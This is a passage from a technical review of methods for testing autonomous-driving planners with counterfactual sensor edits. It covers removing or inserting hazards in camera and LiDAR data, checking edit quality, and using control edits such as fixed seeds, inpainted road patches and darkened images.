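| Is the rest of the image unchanged? | 4.70 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Average | 4.61 | 3.65 | 3.40 |

Zhao and colleagues' remover, ObjectClear, outperforms other removers by the widest margin on shadows and reflections, which fits how they trained it. They used a fixed camera to photograph 2,878 scenes before and after taking an object away, so the model could learn from most of the pairs that an object's shadow disappears with it. Removers built on image generators tend to redraw the whole picture and slightly alter colours far from the gap. To address this, ObjectClear copies the original pixels back wherever it detects neither the object nor its effects.

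The ratings are good evidence that ObjectClear's edits look right to people. They are weaker evidence of how a planner will respond, because a network may respond to patterns that people don't notice. The four questions also didn't cover whether the fill stays the same from one frame to the next. ObjectClear edits each image separately, while DiffuEraser is designed for video. ObjectClear's fill may therefore flicker, which could affect a planner that infers motion from several frames.

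The size of the gap can also confound the results. Panda and colleagues found that removing objects with larger masks tended to change the plan more, with a rank correlation of 0.22, and took this as a sign that larger objects have more influence. That is plausible, since objects that look large in the image are often close. But a larger mask also means more invented pixels, which could explain the correlation too.

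### Other cameras, earlier frames and LiDAR

A plan is blind only if the pedestrian is absent from every image the planner receives. Yang and colleagues edit only the front camera and keep only frames in which no other camera shows the pedestrian. This saves a lot of work, but it excludes people who step in from the side across two camera views. The paper doesn't specify whether the edit extends to the earlier front-camera frames that AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 also receive. If those frames still showed the pedestrian, these two planners could react to a person who had just disappeared from the current frame.

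Manalu and colleagues edit the object out of every camera image that shows it. They detect the object in the first frame in which each camera shows it, use a video segmentation model to extend the mask through the remaining frames, and correct the masks by hand. For Alpamayo 1.5, they made 1,332 masks for 157 objects, or between eight and nine images per object. For AutoVLA, they edited about five images per object.

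Neighbouring cameras overlap, so filling each image separately may give inconsistent versions of what was behind the object. Zhu and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) to measure how far edited images from eight cameras departed from real ones. Removal scored 30.6 when an off-the-shelf model filled each view separately, 26.0 when their own model filled all views jointly from masks, and 23.5 with the final editor. The first two scores also come from different models, so consistency between views explains only part of the improvement from 30.6 to 26.0.

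Panda and colleagues avoid the problem by giving Alpamayo 1 a single still image from the front camera and setting all the other cameras to zero. This keeps the object out of the other views, but it also gives the planner inputs unlike those it normally gets. The zeroed cameras are the same in both runs, so they can't create a difference on their own, but they may change how strongly the planner responds to the front image.

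LiDAR data needs a different kind of repair. Of the six planners that Yang and colleagues tested, only DiffusionDriveV2 uses LiDAR, and for that planner they deleted the points inside the pedestrian's 3D box. However, a pedestrian also blocks the laser beams from reaching the ground and walls behind, so deleting the points leaves a gap in the data. For a pedestrian half a metre wide and 8 m away, the gap is a metre wide at 16 m. A planner that has learned to associate such gaps with solid objects could respond as if the pedestrian were still there.

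Ho, Thach and Zhu (2024) fill this hole in *LiDAR-EDIT*. They divide the space around the sensor into cells by distance and angle, mark the cells that the object occupies and every cell behind them in the same direction, and use a generative model to predict the background there. After they removed all labelled objects from nuScenes scans, an object detector still reported 2.6 objects per scan, compared with 15.5 in artificial scans meant to contain traffic. Ho and colleagues attribute the remaining detections to false alarms.

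A moving object also leaves points at its earlier positions in any system that merges several LiDAR scans to get a denser picture. *Real-Time LiDAR Point Cloud Densification for Low-Latency Spatial Data Transmission* (2026) describes such "ghost" points left by a moving person. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 0.7 m in half a second, so deleting only the points in the current box would miss many of the older ones.

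### Checking that the hazard is gone

Yang and colleagues run Faster R-CNN, an object detector unconnected to the planners, on the images before and after the edit. It finds the pedestrian in 100% of the original images and 8.5% of the edited ones. The rate on the originals matters because a detector that often missed the pedestrian there would make removal look more successful than it was.

The pedestrian is still recognisable after roughly one removal in twelve, and these pairs lower the measured response. Across all edits, removing the pedestrian moved the plans 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as darkening the image did, depending on the planner. With only the edits that passed the detector check, the range was 0.30 to 0.64. The higher figures are probably fairer, but even by those, darkening moved every planner's plans further than removal did.

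This check shows only whether the detector still finds the pedestrian, so it will pass an image with a leftover shadow, a bent lane line or a faint figure that scores just below the detector's threshold. Manalu and colleagues use a broader rule. They reject an edit if the object is still visible, if anything left in the image identifies it, such as the red glare of a removed car's taillights, or if the fill contains a substantial artefact. The planners' new reasoning never described a removed object as present, which suggests that the rule worked. However, strict rejection could skew the sample by excluding more scenes at night and on wet roads, where glare and reflections are most common.

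Panda and colleagues describe no such check, so some of the 2,975 objects in their analysis may still have been partly visible in the edited images. If editing out an object had little effect on the plan, the object may have been unimportant to the planner, or the editor may not have fully removed it.

### Traces outside the mask

With the sun 20 degrees above the horizon, a person 1.7 m tall casts a shadow 4.7 m long, and almost all of it lies outside a mask that follows the body, even one widened by 9 pixels. *EffectLearner* (2026), a method for removing objects from video, lists the traces an object can leave in a scene, including reflections on wet ground and in glass, light that the object emits or blocks, and physical traces such as splashes and dust. In a test of a driving policy, these include headlight beams on the road, reflections in shop windows and the spray behind a lorry.

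Leftover traces of a hazard usually make a planner's response look smaller. If the planner has learned to slow down for a person's long shadow, it slows down in both runs and the difference shrinks. The planner might even treat a shadow with nobody attached to it as an obstacle in its own right, in which case the blind plan could be the more cautious one.

Extending the mask to cover the shadow helps if the outline is accurate. Zhao and colleagues gave RORem masks of the object alone, then masks of the object and its effects, and compared the results with real photographs of the empty scene. On a test set with precise masks, the wider masks improved the match from 24.5 to 27.2 decibels (higher is better). On another set, where the wider masks were coarse, the match worsened from 22.5 to 21.6. *DORS* includes examples in which newer removers erase the object but still leave its shadow or reflection.

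Other road users pose a harder problem because they may have reacted to the hazard. Suppose the car ahead has stopped for a pedestrian. Even a perfect edit that removes the pedestrian leaves that car stopped with its brake lights on, so the correct plan is still to stop. The plans before and after the edit match, and a tester who looked only at the displacement between them would wrongly conclude that the planner ignores pedestrians. Panda and colleagues noticed the same redundancy in their scenes, where a person on a crosswalk and two red lights can each be a reason to stop.

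An editor that removes a hazard might also correct how other road users reacted to it. Motamed, Harvey and colleagues (2026) attempt this for physical effects in *VOID*. They found that existing removal tools handle shadows and reflections well but leave later events unchanged. With these tools, if someone erases the middle of a row of falling dominoes, the rest keep falling. In *VOID*, a vision-language model marks the regions that the removal should affect, and a video generator redraws them. Viewers chose its result over six alternatives in 64.8% of comparisons. However, it learned from simulated collisions and from people handling objects, and predicting what another driver would have done is a different problem from predicting a fall.

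Even a perfect correction of this kind would weaken the test. If the car ahead drives on in the edited version, the blind plan may drive on because it follows that car. A response to the other car would then be mistaken for a response to the pedestrian. It seems better to leave other road users unedited and exclude scenes in which they have visibly reacted. The reaction-required criterion already excludes some of these scenes, because a blind plan that stops behind the stationary car usually never comes near the pedestrian.

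### Braking that the ego status has already recorded

The ego status still reflects the human driver's braking after the pedestrian is removed from the images. Manalu and colleagues keep the motion history unchanged so that only the images differ. Yang and colleagues give the logged speed and acceleration to the three planners that work from a bird's-eye view.

Recorded braking can hide a response. For example, the ego vehicle is travelling at 6 m/s and slowing by 2 m/s every second for a pedestrian 12 m ahead. A planner that simply continues the braking covers 8.75 m in 2.5 seconds whether or not the pedestrian is in the images, so the plan displacement is zero. The blind plan also keeps 1.85 m of clearance under Yang and colleagues' formula, so the scene doesn't count as a reaction-required case and is filtered out. Without that filter, the tester would record a failure to react, even though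 a planner that did see the pedestrian might have produced the same plan.

The ego status is identical in both runs, so it can't produce a false difference by itself. It can only make the images matter less, to a degree that depends on the planner.

The simplest remedy is to use an earlier frame, provided the pedestrian is already visible in it. One second earlier, as the driver began to brake, the car was travelling at 8 m/s with the pedestrian 19 m away. A blind plan that holds this speed covers 20 m in 2.5 seconds and hits the pedestrian, so the planner now has to react, and it cannot infer this from the ego status. Replaying the scene at another speed can also work if the acceleration and recent positions are changed to match. If the speed were set to 8 m/s but the original deceleration were kept, the planner could still infer that the car is braking.

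## Inserting a hazard into the sensor data

Removal works only on hazards that a recording contains, and the human driver has usually responded to those with time to spare. To test a planner on rarer hazards, the tester can add them to a recording of an uneventful drive.

Inserting hazards supplies many more test cases. Among Yang and colleagues' Singapore scenes, only 53 cases required a reaction at the recorded speed. Theodoridis and colleagues found 4,273 recordings in which they could put a hazard in the car's way, and inserted three objects at four distances each, producing 51,276 edited scenes. The same figure is used at all four distances, so the same person may stand half a second ahead of the car in one version and two seconds ahead in another. If the planner brakes in only one of them, the distance is the likely reason. Recorded drives hardly ever allow such a comparison.

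Inserting a hazard also avoids two problems with removing one. The ego status contains no braking for the hazard, because the human driver had nothing to brake for, and no other driver has reacted to it. But the other drivers' lack of reaction may look odd when a person is standing in the road.

The main drawback is that an inserted hazard may not look realistic. With insertion, any flaw in the edit is in the input that shows the hazard, where it can mislead the tester in two ways. A planner that brakes for a strange patch of pixels seems to avoid the pedestrian, while one that doesn't recognize the inserted figure as a person seems to ignore pedestrians.

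The tester also can no longer use the human driver's path as a standard, because that path may now run through the hazard. There may be several good responses. *ExceptionDrive* therefore accepts slowing, stopping, yielding or going around, depending on the hazard, and scores a plan by its distance from the hazard.

### Drawing a 3D object into the recorded images

Theodoridis and colleagues use compositing, which means rendering a 3D model and laying it over the photograph. Their models are 42 human figures and seven cars. The look-ahead time determines where the object is placed. A standing pedestrian faces the approaching car. A stationary car points the same way as the ego vehicle, with its rear bumper exactly where the ego vehicle's front bumper would arrive. A crossing pedestrian has motion blur and appears at a different phase of the walk in each frame.

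The object must be inserted in an empty spot. The procedure rejects a spot if, at any of the four moments in the input history, the object's box contains five or more LiDAR points that are more than 15 cm above the ground. On NAVSIM, these moments span 1.5 seconds, so the check also excludes most spots that another car has just driven over. For a crossing pedestrian, the procedure also checks the rest of the walking route at 25 cm intervals.

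The object then has to stand at the right height. A planner with a single camera probably judges distance partly by where an object meets the road. If the camera is 1.5 m above the road and a pedestrian 10 m away floats 10 cm too high, the feet appear to touch the road at 10.7 m. To prevent this, Theodoridis and colleagues fit a plane to the LiDAR points within 4 m of the object. They accept the fit only if at least 80 points lie within 12 cm of the plane and the typical deviation is no more than 9 cm. On NAVSIM, they refit the plane for pedestrians in every frame, which compensates for small alignment errors between frames. They keep the car in a single position because refitting would make it jitter.

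Blender, a 3D graphics program, renders the object for up to four cameras at each of the four moments, and a further step distorts each rendering to match the camera's lens. The colour of the light comes from the sky in the recorded images. The renderer adds a soft shadow where the object touches the ground but no shadow cast by the sun, so an inserted pedestrian lacks the long shadow that real people nearby have on a sunny day.

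A parked car in front of the pedestrian should hide part of the figure. To work out which part, the procedure estimates the relative depth of every pixel in the scene with Depth Anything V2, a network that needs only one image, and uses LiDAR to convert the result into metres. It hides a pixel of the object only if the scene at that point is closer by at least 55 cm or 4.5% of the object's distance, whichever is larger, and LiDAR evidence supports the decision. Theodoridis and colleagues checked 100 random views from PhysicalAI-AV by hand and found no mistakes, which puts the error rate for such views below 3% with 95% confidence.

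The last steps match the object to the photograph. They add slight blur and camera noise, adjust the white balance, and apply PCT-Net, a network that fits a pasted object's colours to its surroundings. All pixels outside the object and its shadow keep their original values, and a program confirms this for every edited image.

That final check is the method's main strength. Both runs also use the same random seed, so any difference between the two plans must come from the inserted pixels. Image editors that slightly recolour the whole picture can't guarantee this. However, the check can't show whether the planner treats those pixels as a person or as something strange in the road.

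The tester also has to edit the images that the planner actually uses. AutoVLA's paper describes front-left and front-right cameras, but its released code loads images from two cameras that point about 112 degrees away from straight ahead. Theodoridis and colleagues followed the code, left those side images unedited, and dropped the 14 samples in which the crossing pedestrian would have appeared in them.

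### Describing the hazard to an image editor

A library of 3D models limits the tester to the objects in it. *ExceptionDrive* avoids this limit by describing the hazard in words to an image editor. Its 21 tasks fall into six families:

- sudden emergence
- lane blockage
- conflicts over bypassing and gaps
- conflicts over signals and rules
- intersection conflicts
- road-surface hazards, such as a collapsed patch of road

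The process started with 850 nuScenes scenes, which gave 17,850 combinations of scene and task. A vision-language model checked whether the hazard could plausibly occur in each combination and accepted 3,446, or 19%. For each of these, it chose the camera views to edit, specified the hazard's position relative to the car and wrote instructions for each view, which an image editor carried out. A vision-language model then reviewed the results for realism, visibility, agreement between views and preservation of the original scene, and approved 3,181 pairs.

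People inspected a random sample of 168 approved pairs and confirmed 163. At that rate, about 95 of the 3,181 pairs would be faulty, though with sampling error the number could be as high as about 200. That share is small, but it could matter when comparing planners on rarer hazards. Signal and rule conflicts, for example, make up only 3.6% of the benchmark, or about 115 pairs.

The editor may alter the rest of the scene even when the instructions tell it not to. *HorizonWeaver* (2026), which presents an editor for driving scenes, reports that existing instruction-based editors struggle to preserve the rest of a crowded street scene and to follow detailed instructions accurately. In a paired test, an unrequested change to a lane marking may change the driving policy's plan, and the tester would then mistake this for a response to the hazard.

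An inserted object may also be inconsistent across cameras. *ExceptionDrive* has no geometric module to prevent this and relies on separate instructions for each view and on the reviewing model's judgement. A fallen load could therefore appear slightly nearer in one camera than in the next, even if neither image looks wrong on its own. Compositing avoids this problem by using the same 3D position for the object in every camera.

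The position of the hazard is also less certain than in compositing, which starts from a known position. *ExceptionDrive* locates the hazard after the edit using BEVFormer, a network that builds a bird's-eye view from camera images and provides the four corners of a region on the ground. *ExceptionDrive* then checks each region against the intended location, the images and the camera calibration. An error of a metre could make a plan that clears the hazard appear to hit it, or the reverse.

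If a plan runs through a correctly located hazard region, it is unsafe in the edited scene, whatever caused it. But a plan that stays clear of the region may not be a response to the hazard. *ExceptionDrive* scores safety only on the edited scene and uses the original plan only to measure how far the plan moved, so a planner that was never going to reach the hazard gets the same safety score as one that steered away from it. Scoring the original plan against the same region would distinguish the two.

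Compositing gives firmer evidence than *ExceptionDrive* about whether a hazard causes a change in the planner's behavior, but it covers far fewer situations. Theodoridis and colleagues' main benchmark includes only three kinds of object, always close ahead on the car's path. Compositing seems better suited to testing whether a planner responds to a hazard at all, while *ExceptionDrive* seems better suited to finding types of hazard that the planner handles badly.

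The instruction method is easier to control when fewer edits are allowed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), a language model proposes at most one change per scene from a fixed list, and the test skips the scene if the proposal is invalid. Only the front camera image changes, while the car's past motion and intended route stay the same. This procedure is simple, but it suits only planners and hazards for which the front camera is enough.

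### Placing a generated object in a 3D box

*MObI*, by Buburuzan, Sharma and colleagues, generates an object at a specified position. Given one photograph of an object and a 3D box, the model inserts the object into the box, editing the camera image and the LiDAR data together. Testing planners that use both sensors requires both edits, but compositing for camera-only planners can leave the LiDAR data unchanged.

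To test the result, Buburuzan and colleagues replaced 372 real cars and pedestrians with generated versions in the same positions and ran an object detector that uses both sensors. Its average position error rose from 0.15 to 0.30 m for cars and from 0.10 to 0.14 m for pedestrians. Its error in estimating which way a car faced rose from about 1 to 9 degrees. Errors of this size should rarely change whether a stationary car appears to block the lane, though they could matter for a plan that passes close to it.

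The test put objects back where real ones had been, which is easier than adding a hazard to an empty road. Buburuzan and colleagues note that the model can fail when an object's position doesn't suit the scene, such as a lorry on the pavement. Hazards are often objects in unsuitable places, so the model may fail in the cases testers most want to create. It can also alter background objects inside the edited area.

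### Rebuilding or generating the whole scene

Testers can also rebuild the recorded street as a 3D model and render every image from it. They can then add and move vehicles and let the planner keep driving, because the renderer can produce the view from wherever the car goes. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) uses this method to set the ego vehicle on a collision course with another vehicle that is stationary, approaching head-on or crossing from the side. Its renderer handles only rigid objects, so the tests contain no pedestrians. *HUGSIM* (2024) offers more than 400 scenarios built from over 70 recorded sequences. *RealEngine* (2025) rebuilds NAVSIM scenes and, according to Löwens and colleagues, includes 21 safety tests with inserted road users.

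*Sim-on-Wheels* (2023), an earlier alternative, inserted virtual jaywalkers and obstacles into the live camera stream of a real car driving around a test area. Such a test uses the car's real brakes and tyres without endangering anyone, but it requires a vehicle, a test area and a real-time renderer.

When the whole image is rendered, the tester can still make a matched pair by rendering the scene with and without the hazard. Cercola and colleagues do this in CARLA, keeping the site, car motion and camera input the same in both versions. However, neither version matches the original sensor data. The planner may drive differently in both than it would on real images, and comparing the two versions wouldn't reveal this.

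This happens even without an inserted hazard. *DecoupleGS* (2026) gave UniAD, an end-to-end planner, real images and then images from four simulators. Its average error was 0.76 m on the real images and between 0.82 and 1.15 m on the rendered ones. The shortest time to collision fell from 3.5 seconds to between 2.4 and 3.3, so the planner looked more dangerous than it was on real images. The differences were smallest with the paper's own simulator.

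The same question applies to generated video. For *Drive&Gen*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Waymo to generate driving videos from a description of the road, the vehicles' positions, the weather and the time of day. For each recorded scene, they drew ten plans from a planner that saw the real video and ten from the same planner when it saw a generated video of the same layout. They measured the distance between the two groups of plans, then shuffled the plans between the groups 1,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce a larger distance.

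This test found no significant difference in 69.6% of scenes. The figure would be about 95% if the planner responded identically to real and generated video. The planner therefore treats many generated scenes much like real ones, but chance does not explain the difference in roughly a quarter of scenes. The true share may be higher, because the test is not very sensitive. When Wang and colleagues withheld the positions of other road users from the generator, so that cars appeared in the wrong places, the test still found no significant difference in 55.3% of scenes.

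Visual realism was a poor guide to the planner's response. Withholding those positions hardly changed the Fréchet video distance, a standard measure of how realistic generated video is (39.9 with the positions and 39.0 without, where lower is better). But the planner's average error over five seconds rose from 0.86 m on the normal generated video to 1.12 m, compared with 0.75 m on real video. The videos were only 128 by 128 pixels, so newer generators may do better. *FlowSim* (2026) similarly argues that a simulation using rendered scenes is faithful only if its images also produce the same internal representation in the driving model as real sensor data would.

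A paired test on recorded scenes works better when the edit changes as few pixels as possible. Rendering the whole scene is worthwhile when the planner has to keep driving after its first plan, because edited recordings don't allow that.

### Whether planners ignore objects because they look false

A planner that drives through an inserted pedestrian may have failed to recognise the figure or treated it as a flaw in the image. If so, the test would show little about how the planner responds to real people. Theodoridis and colleagues ran two checks to address this objection.

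In a first check of the edited front-camera images, D-FINE-X, an ordinary object detector, found the inserted object in 99.3% of the images where it was in view. A detection counted only if the detector reported the right kind of object in the right place and had not reported one there in the original image. The rate was lowest, at 95.7%, for standing pedestrians two seconds ahead on PhysicalAI-AV, whose wide-angle camera makes distant objects look small. Most of the missed objects were only partly in view or poorly lit.

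The second check used the 308 NAVSIM scenes with a real, nearly stationary vehicle ahead, and altered the ego status instead of inserting an object. The three single-frame planners were ReCogDrive, a VLA, and the world-action models DriveWAM and SimWAM. The table gives the share of safe plans, meaning those that caused no collision and stayed in the drivable area.

| Time until the car would reach the vehicle | ReCogDrive | DriveWAM | SimWAM |
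|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.0 second | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.5 seconds | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 2.0 seconds | 22.7% | 28.9% | 23.4% |
| Average | 5.9% | 7.4% | 5.8% |

Without the 0.5-second cases, in which no car could have stopped in time, the averages would be between 8% and 10%. The 1.5-second row is stronger evidence, because braking at 3 m/s² or less would have been enough in every scene, yet almost none of the plans were safe. The vehicles were real, so an artificial appearance can't explain these failures.

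This makes appearance much less likely to be the main reason for the failures with inserted objects, though it could still contribute. At 2.0 seconds, 23 to 29% of plans were safe with a real vehicle ahead, compared with 2 to 6% when Theodoridis and colleagues inserted a car into other NAVSIM scenes. The inserted car may be less convincing, but the cars in the real-vehicle scenes were also mostly slower, with a median of 12 km/h, and many of those scenes probably contained other reasons to stop, such as a queue or a red light. At 1.5 seconds, fewer than 4% of plans were safe with either kind of car.

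The real-vehicle check has other limits. It includes no pedestrians, and it leaves out AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models, which use several frames. It also has no version of each scene without the vehicle, so the results show that the plans were unsafe but not whether the planner had slowed down a little for the vehicle. In 54 of the 308 scenes, the vehicle ahead moved off within four seconds, but the scoring held it in place, so a planner that correctly expected the queue to move would have counted as unsafe.

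A detector's success shows that a network trained to find objects can recognise the inserted object, but planning a path is a different task. A detector may also mark a person on a poster. The planner's own output is more direct evidence. The reasoning that the Alpamayo models wrote for PhysicalAI-AV scenes usually gave an inserted pedestrian as a reason to slow or stop, although the plan often still led to a collision. Cercola and colleagues found something similar in CARLA, where a simple classifier could detect almost perfectly whether an obstacle was present from Alpamayo 1.5's internal image representation.

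An unnatural position doesn't explain the failures either. Alpamayo 1.5 often hit a stopped vehicle in reconstructed scenes where Cercola and colleagues had taken a car that was already driving ahead and stopped it at a position it had occupied in the recording. The whole scene was a reconstruction, however, so this test doesn't rule out an effect of rendering in general.

Neither of Theodoridis and colleagues' checks addresses the opposite error, in which a planner brakes because an edit looks strange. This error hardly matters while planners mostly fail to brake, but it will matter for a planner that passes. When Theodoridis and colleagues trained ReCogDrive on edited scenes, they included scenes with the same objects placed harmlessly to the side so that it wouldn't learn to brake for any sign of editing.

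## Control edits: what the plan change is compared with

After an edit removes a pedestrian, the plan may move by half a metre because the pedestrian is gone, because a few thousand pixels changed, or because the planner used different random numbers. The displacement alone doesn't distinguish these causes. Testing more scenes makes the average displacement more precise but doesn't separate them.

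Control edits, which leave the correct plan unchanged, help show whether the planner is responding to the hazard or to something else about the edit. Each control accounts only for what it has in common with the hazard edit. Repainting a patch of empty road involves the same inpainting as erasing a pedestrian, so it shows how much of the response could come from the inpainting. It can't show whether the planner would respond just as much to the removal of a litter bin.

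| Comparison | What the tester changes | Explanation it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun with another seed | only the planner's random numbers | the plan would have moved without any edit | what in the edit moved the plan |
| Inpainting patch on empty road | a patch of road, replaced by generated road | the plan moved because of flaws in the fill | whether any object of that size would have the same effect |
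| Irrelevant or off-path object | an object that calls for no reaction | the plan moves whenever an object appears or disappears | whether the response to the hazard makes the plan safer |
| Darker lighting | nearly every pixel, but no object | lighting affects the planner more than the hazard does | what caused the response to the hazard edit |
| Blanked cameras | every image, replaced by a blank one | one planner's response is larger only because its plans move more in general | whether the response is large enough to avoid a collision |

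Blanking the cameras isn't strictly a control, because a car that suddenly cannot see should change its plan. The resulting displacement provides a scale for the others.

### Running the planner again with new random numbers

Many recent planners generate their plans from random noise. The Alpamayo models, for example, turn a set of random numbers into a path over several steps. The seed, a number used to start the random-number generator, determines the noise, so changing the seed can change the path even when the images are identical.

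Theodoridis and colleagues measured how much a plan changes when only the noise changes. They ran both Alpamayo models on 300 unedited scenes from PhysicalAI-AV, then ran them again with new noise but the same written reasoning. Over four seconds, the plans moved by an average of 0.68 m for Alpamayo 1.5 and 0.69 m for Alpamayo 2, and by the end they were almost 2 m apart. A tester who erased a pedestrian and also let the noise change could therefore record a displacement of about 0.7 m from a planner that had ignored the pedestrian.

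The remedy is to give both runs of a pair the same seed, so that only the edit can make the plans differ. An edit with no influence then produces zero displacement. Theodoridis and colleagues derive the seed from the scene's identifier and use it for both the written reasoning and the path. Yang and colleagues fixed the noise for DiffusionDrive but don't mention doing so for Alpamayo 1.5, so some of that planner's measured response to their edits may be noise.

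Sharing a seed keeps differences in random noise out of a single comparison, but the result can still depend on which seed the tester picked. The planner may brake for the pedestrian with one seed but not with another. Panda and colleagues ranked the objects in each scene by how far removing each one moved Alpamayo 1's plan, and repeated this with three seeds. Of the objects in the top three, only 14.6% kept their exact rank across seeds, and 39.7% stayed in the top three.

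The ranking is more stable than a random order would be. The scenes contain about 15 objects on average, so if the order were random, an object in the top three would stay there about 21% of the time in one further run and about 4% of the time in both of two further runs. But a claim such as "this cyclist influenced the plan most" is unreliable if it is based on one seed. It is better to use the same seed within each pair and average the results over several seeds. Manalu and colleagues do this with three seeds in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*.

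Sharing a seed works less well in closed loop. Once the two plans differ, the simulated cars reach different positions and receive images that differ by more than the edit, so comparing their later plans no longer isolates the edit's effect. The tester can instead repeat the whole unedited drive to see how much the outcome varies without an edit. Cercola and colleagues did this after placing a stationary vehicle in the car's lane in 24 reconstructed scenes. Adding the vehicle raised the share of drives with a frontal collision by 54 percentage points. Repeating the unedited drives produced no comparable change, so chance variation between runs does not explain the increase.

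### Repainting road where nobody stood

Erasing a pedestrian leaves a patch of generated pixels. To find out how much these pixels affect the plan, Yang and colleagues pasted inpainted patches onto empty road. The plans moved 5 to 17% as far as they did when a pedestrian was erased. If erasing a pedestrian moves a plan by 30 cm, flaws in the patch would account for 1.5 to 5 cm of that.

Removing the pedestrian moved the planners' plans 6 to 20 times as far as the patches did. This is fairly strong evidence that the planners respond to something about the pedestrian, because a difference that large would be hard to explain if they were only reacting to an odd texture in the road.

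The figure may still be too low, because empty road is easier to inpaint than the background behind a real pedestrian. The model only has to continue the tarmac, whereas a pedestrian may be in front of a kerb, a crosswalk or the side of a parked car. The patch should therefore match the pedestrian's mask in size, lie at a similar distance and cover a background that is similarly difficult to inpaint. An average can also obscure a few scenes in which the patch moved the plan a long way, so reporting the patch effect for each scene would help.

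### Objects that call for no reaction

Even with a perfect fill, erasing a pedestrian removes an upright object from the scene. Some planners may change their plans whenever such an object disappears, wherever it stood. To check this, the tester can remove or insert an object that shouldn't affect the plan. Yang and colleagues remove pedestrians who require no reaction and compute a specificity score from how steady the plan stays.

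In Panda and colleagues' tables, removing a person moved Alpamayo 1's plan by an average of 0.46 m, removing a traffic light moved it by 0.48 m, and removing a fire hydrant moved it by 0.54 m. A hydrant hardly ever gives a driver a reason to do anything, so a displacement of half a metre isn't by itself evidence that the planner responds to people. These figures don't show that hydrants matter more than people, because there were only 17 hydrants, compared with 604 people, and they stood in different scenes.

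For insertion tests, the harmless scenes that Theodoridis and colleagues made for training look like a very good control. Each contains the same 3D model as its hazardous counterpart, shifted 4 m to the side of the car's future path. The researchers also turned the inserted car to face the other way and had the walking pedestrian move parallel to the road instead of crossing it. They kept a harmless version only if the human driver's recorded path stayed at least 1 m from the object.

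Testing with this pair would hold nearly everything constant except whether the object is in the way. The rendering, lighting and colour matching are the same. An object that was 10 m straight ahead is 10.8 m away after the shift, so it looks only about 7% smaller. The match is worse at close range, where 3 m becomes 5 m. The correct plan is also somewhat uncertain, since a careful driver may slow down a little when passing a person with a metre to spare. A small response to the harmless version would therefore be acceptable, but it should be much weaker than the response to the hazardous one.

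#### A traffic sign and a sign that means nothing

Students at Carnegie Mellon University tested RAP, a planner trained on nuPlan recordings, by inserting speed limit signs, school zone signs and stop signs into the camera images. As a control, they inserted a sign that had nothing to do with traffic. They divided each plan displacement by the car's speed, which gives a result in seconds. At 8 m/s, a displacement of 0.8 m counts as 0.1 seconds.

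The traffic signs hardly moved the plan, and their effect was statistically indistinguishable from that of the meaningless sign at every speed tested. The control is useful because edits nearly always move a plan slightly. Without it, someone could take the small displacement after a stop sign as a weak response to the sign's meaning.

A finding of "no response" also needs evidence that the test could have detected a response. The students have some evidence of this, because large debris and road blockages changed RAP's plans at low speeds under the same measure. A finding of no response is most informative for stop signs. A car already below the speed limit doesn't need a new plan when it reaches a speed limit sign, so ignoring the sign may be correct.

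The same project lacks a control of this kind for its comparison of debris sizes. Large debris moved RAP's plans much more than small debris, and the students suggest that RAP responds to how much of the image an object fills rather than to what the object is. This is possible, but large debris is also more dangerous to hit, so a good planner would show the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, the students would need something equally large but harmless, such as the same debris beside the road.

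#### A control that could not fail

The tester has to choose control objects independently of whatever the test is meant to judge. Guo and colleagues describe how this can go wrong in CADET, their audit of planners that rely on irrelevant objects. CADET finds these objects and tries to repair the planner by masking them, which hides them from the part that produces the plan. To check whether the repair worked, the tester deletes irrelevant objects and calculates a stability score, which is closer to 1 the less the plan moves.

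One of the repairs compared calculates from each object's position, speed, type and detection confidence whether it could physically affect the car, and masks every object that scores low. The stability test chose objects for deletion by the same calculation, which is the obvious way to pick them. The repair had already hidden those objects, so deleting them changed nothing. The repair scored exactly 1.00 on all four simulated planners, and would have done so whether or not the planners had ever relied on the objects.

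Guo and colleagues replaced this test with two others, both in computer-generated scenes where they knew which objects mattered. One deletes stationary objects that are clearly outside the car's path, chosen without the calculation. The other inserts an irrelevant object that did not exist when the repair was made.

| Repair | Original test | Deleting known irrelevant objects | Inserting a new object | Share of objects masked |
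|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.797 | 0.795 | 0.822 | none |
| Mask everything that physically cannot matter | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 67% |
| Mask only what the planner also relies on | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.969 | 13% |

The scores changed little, though the original test was 0.064 too lenient on a simulated planner that relied more heavily on irrelevant objects. The more serious fault was that the original test couldn't have given the second repair a bad score. Even the corrected scores favour that repair, because it hides two thirds of the objects in the scene. A planner that sees almost nothing is very stable, so a stability score means little unless the tester also checks that the planner still responds to real hazards.

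A tester can easily make a similar mistake with edited images by removing several objects and treating those that barely change the plan as irrelevant. The planner will then pass any control that uses them. Choosing the control objects by their positions and movements before running the planner is safer.

### Making the scene darker

The best-developed control comes from Yang and colleagues, who compare each pedestrian removal with a change of lighting. They run the planner on three versions of a scene: the original (O), one with the pedestrian removed (R) and one that looks like night (N). This gives two displacements:

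F = D(plan from O, plan from R)

I = D(plan from O, plan from N)

D is the plan displacement, here averaged over steps of 0.1 seconds up to 2.5 seconds. Yang and colleagues call F the faithfulness displacement and I the interference displacement. They then divide the average of F over all scenes by the average of I:

ratio = mean(F) / mean(I)

A planner that responds to pedestrians and ignores the lighting would have a ratio far above 1.

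The night version is a calculation on the image and not a photograph taken after dark. For an image f with pixel values between 0 and 1, the formula is:

N(f) = clip[g · (sat(f))^γ · τ + σ · ε]

Here, sat reduces colour saturation to 45%. The exponent γ = 2.2 darkens the middle tones most, g = 0.45 dims the whole image, and τ adds a blue tint. The last term adds random camera noise ε of strength σ = 7/255, and clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. Without the tint and noise, a white pixel falls from 1 to 0.45 and a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to 0.10.

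The results below are for nuScenes frames. Clearance is the average gap to the pedestrian over the plan, and the ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Planner | Ratio of F to I | Planned speed in the dark | Clearance in the dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.23 (0.17 to 0.30) | 37% faster | 0.37 m less |
| LTF | 0.23 (0.19 to 0.28) | 12% faster | 0.24 m less |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.47 (0.37 to 0.58) | 8% slower | 0.15 m more |
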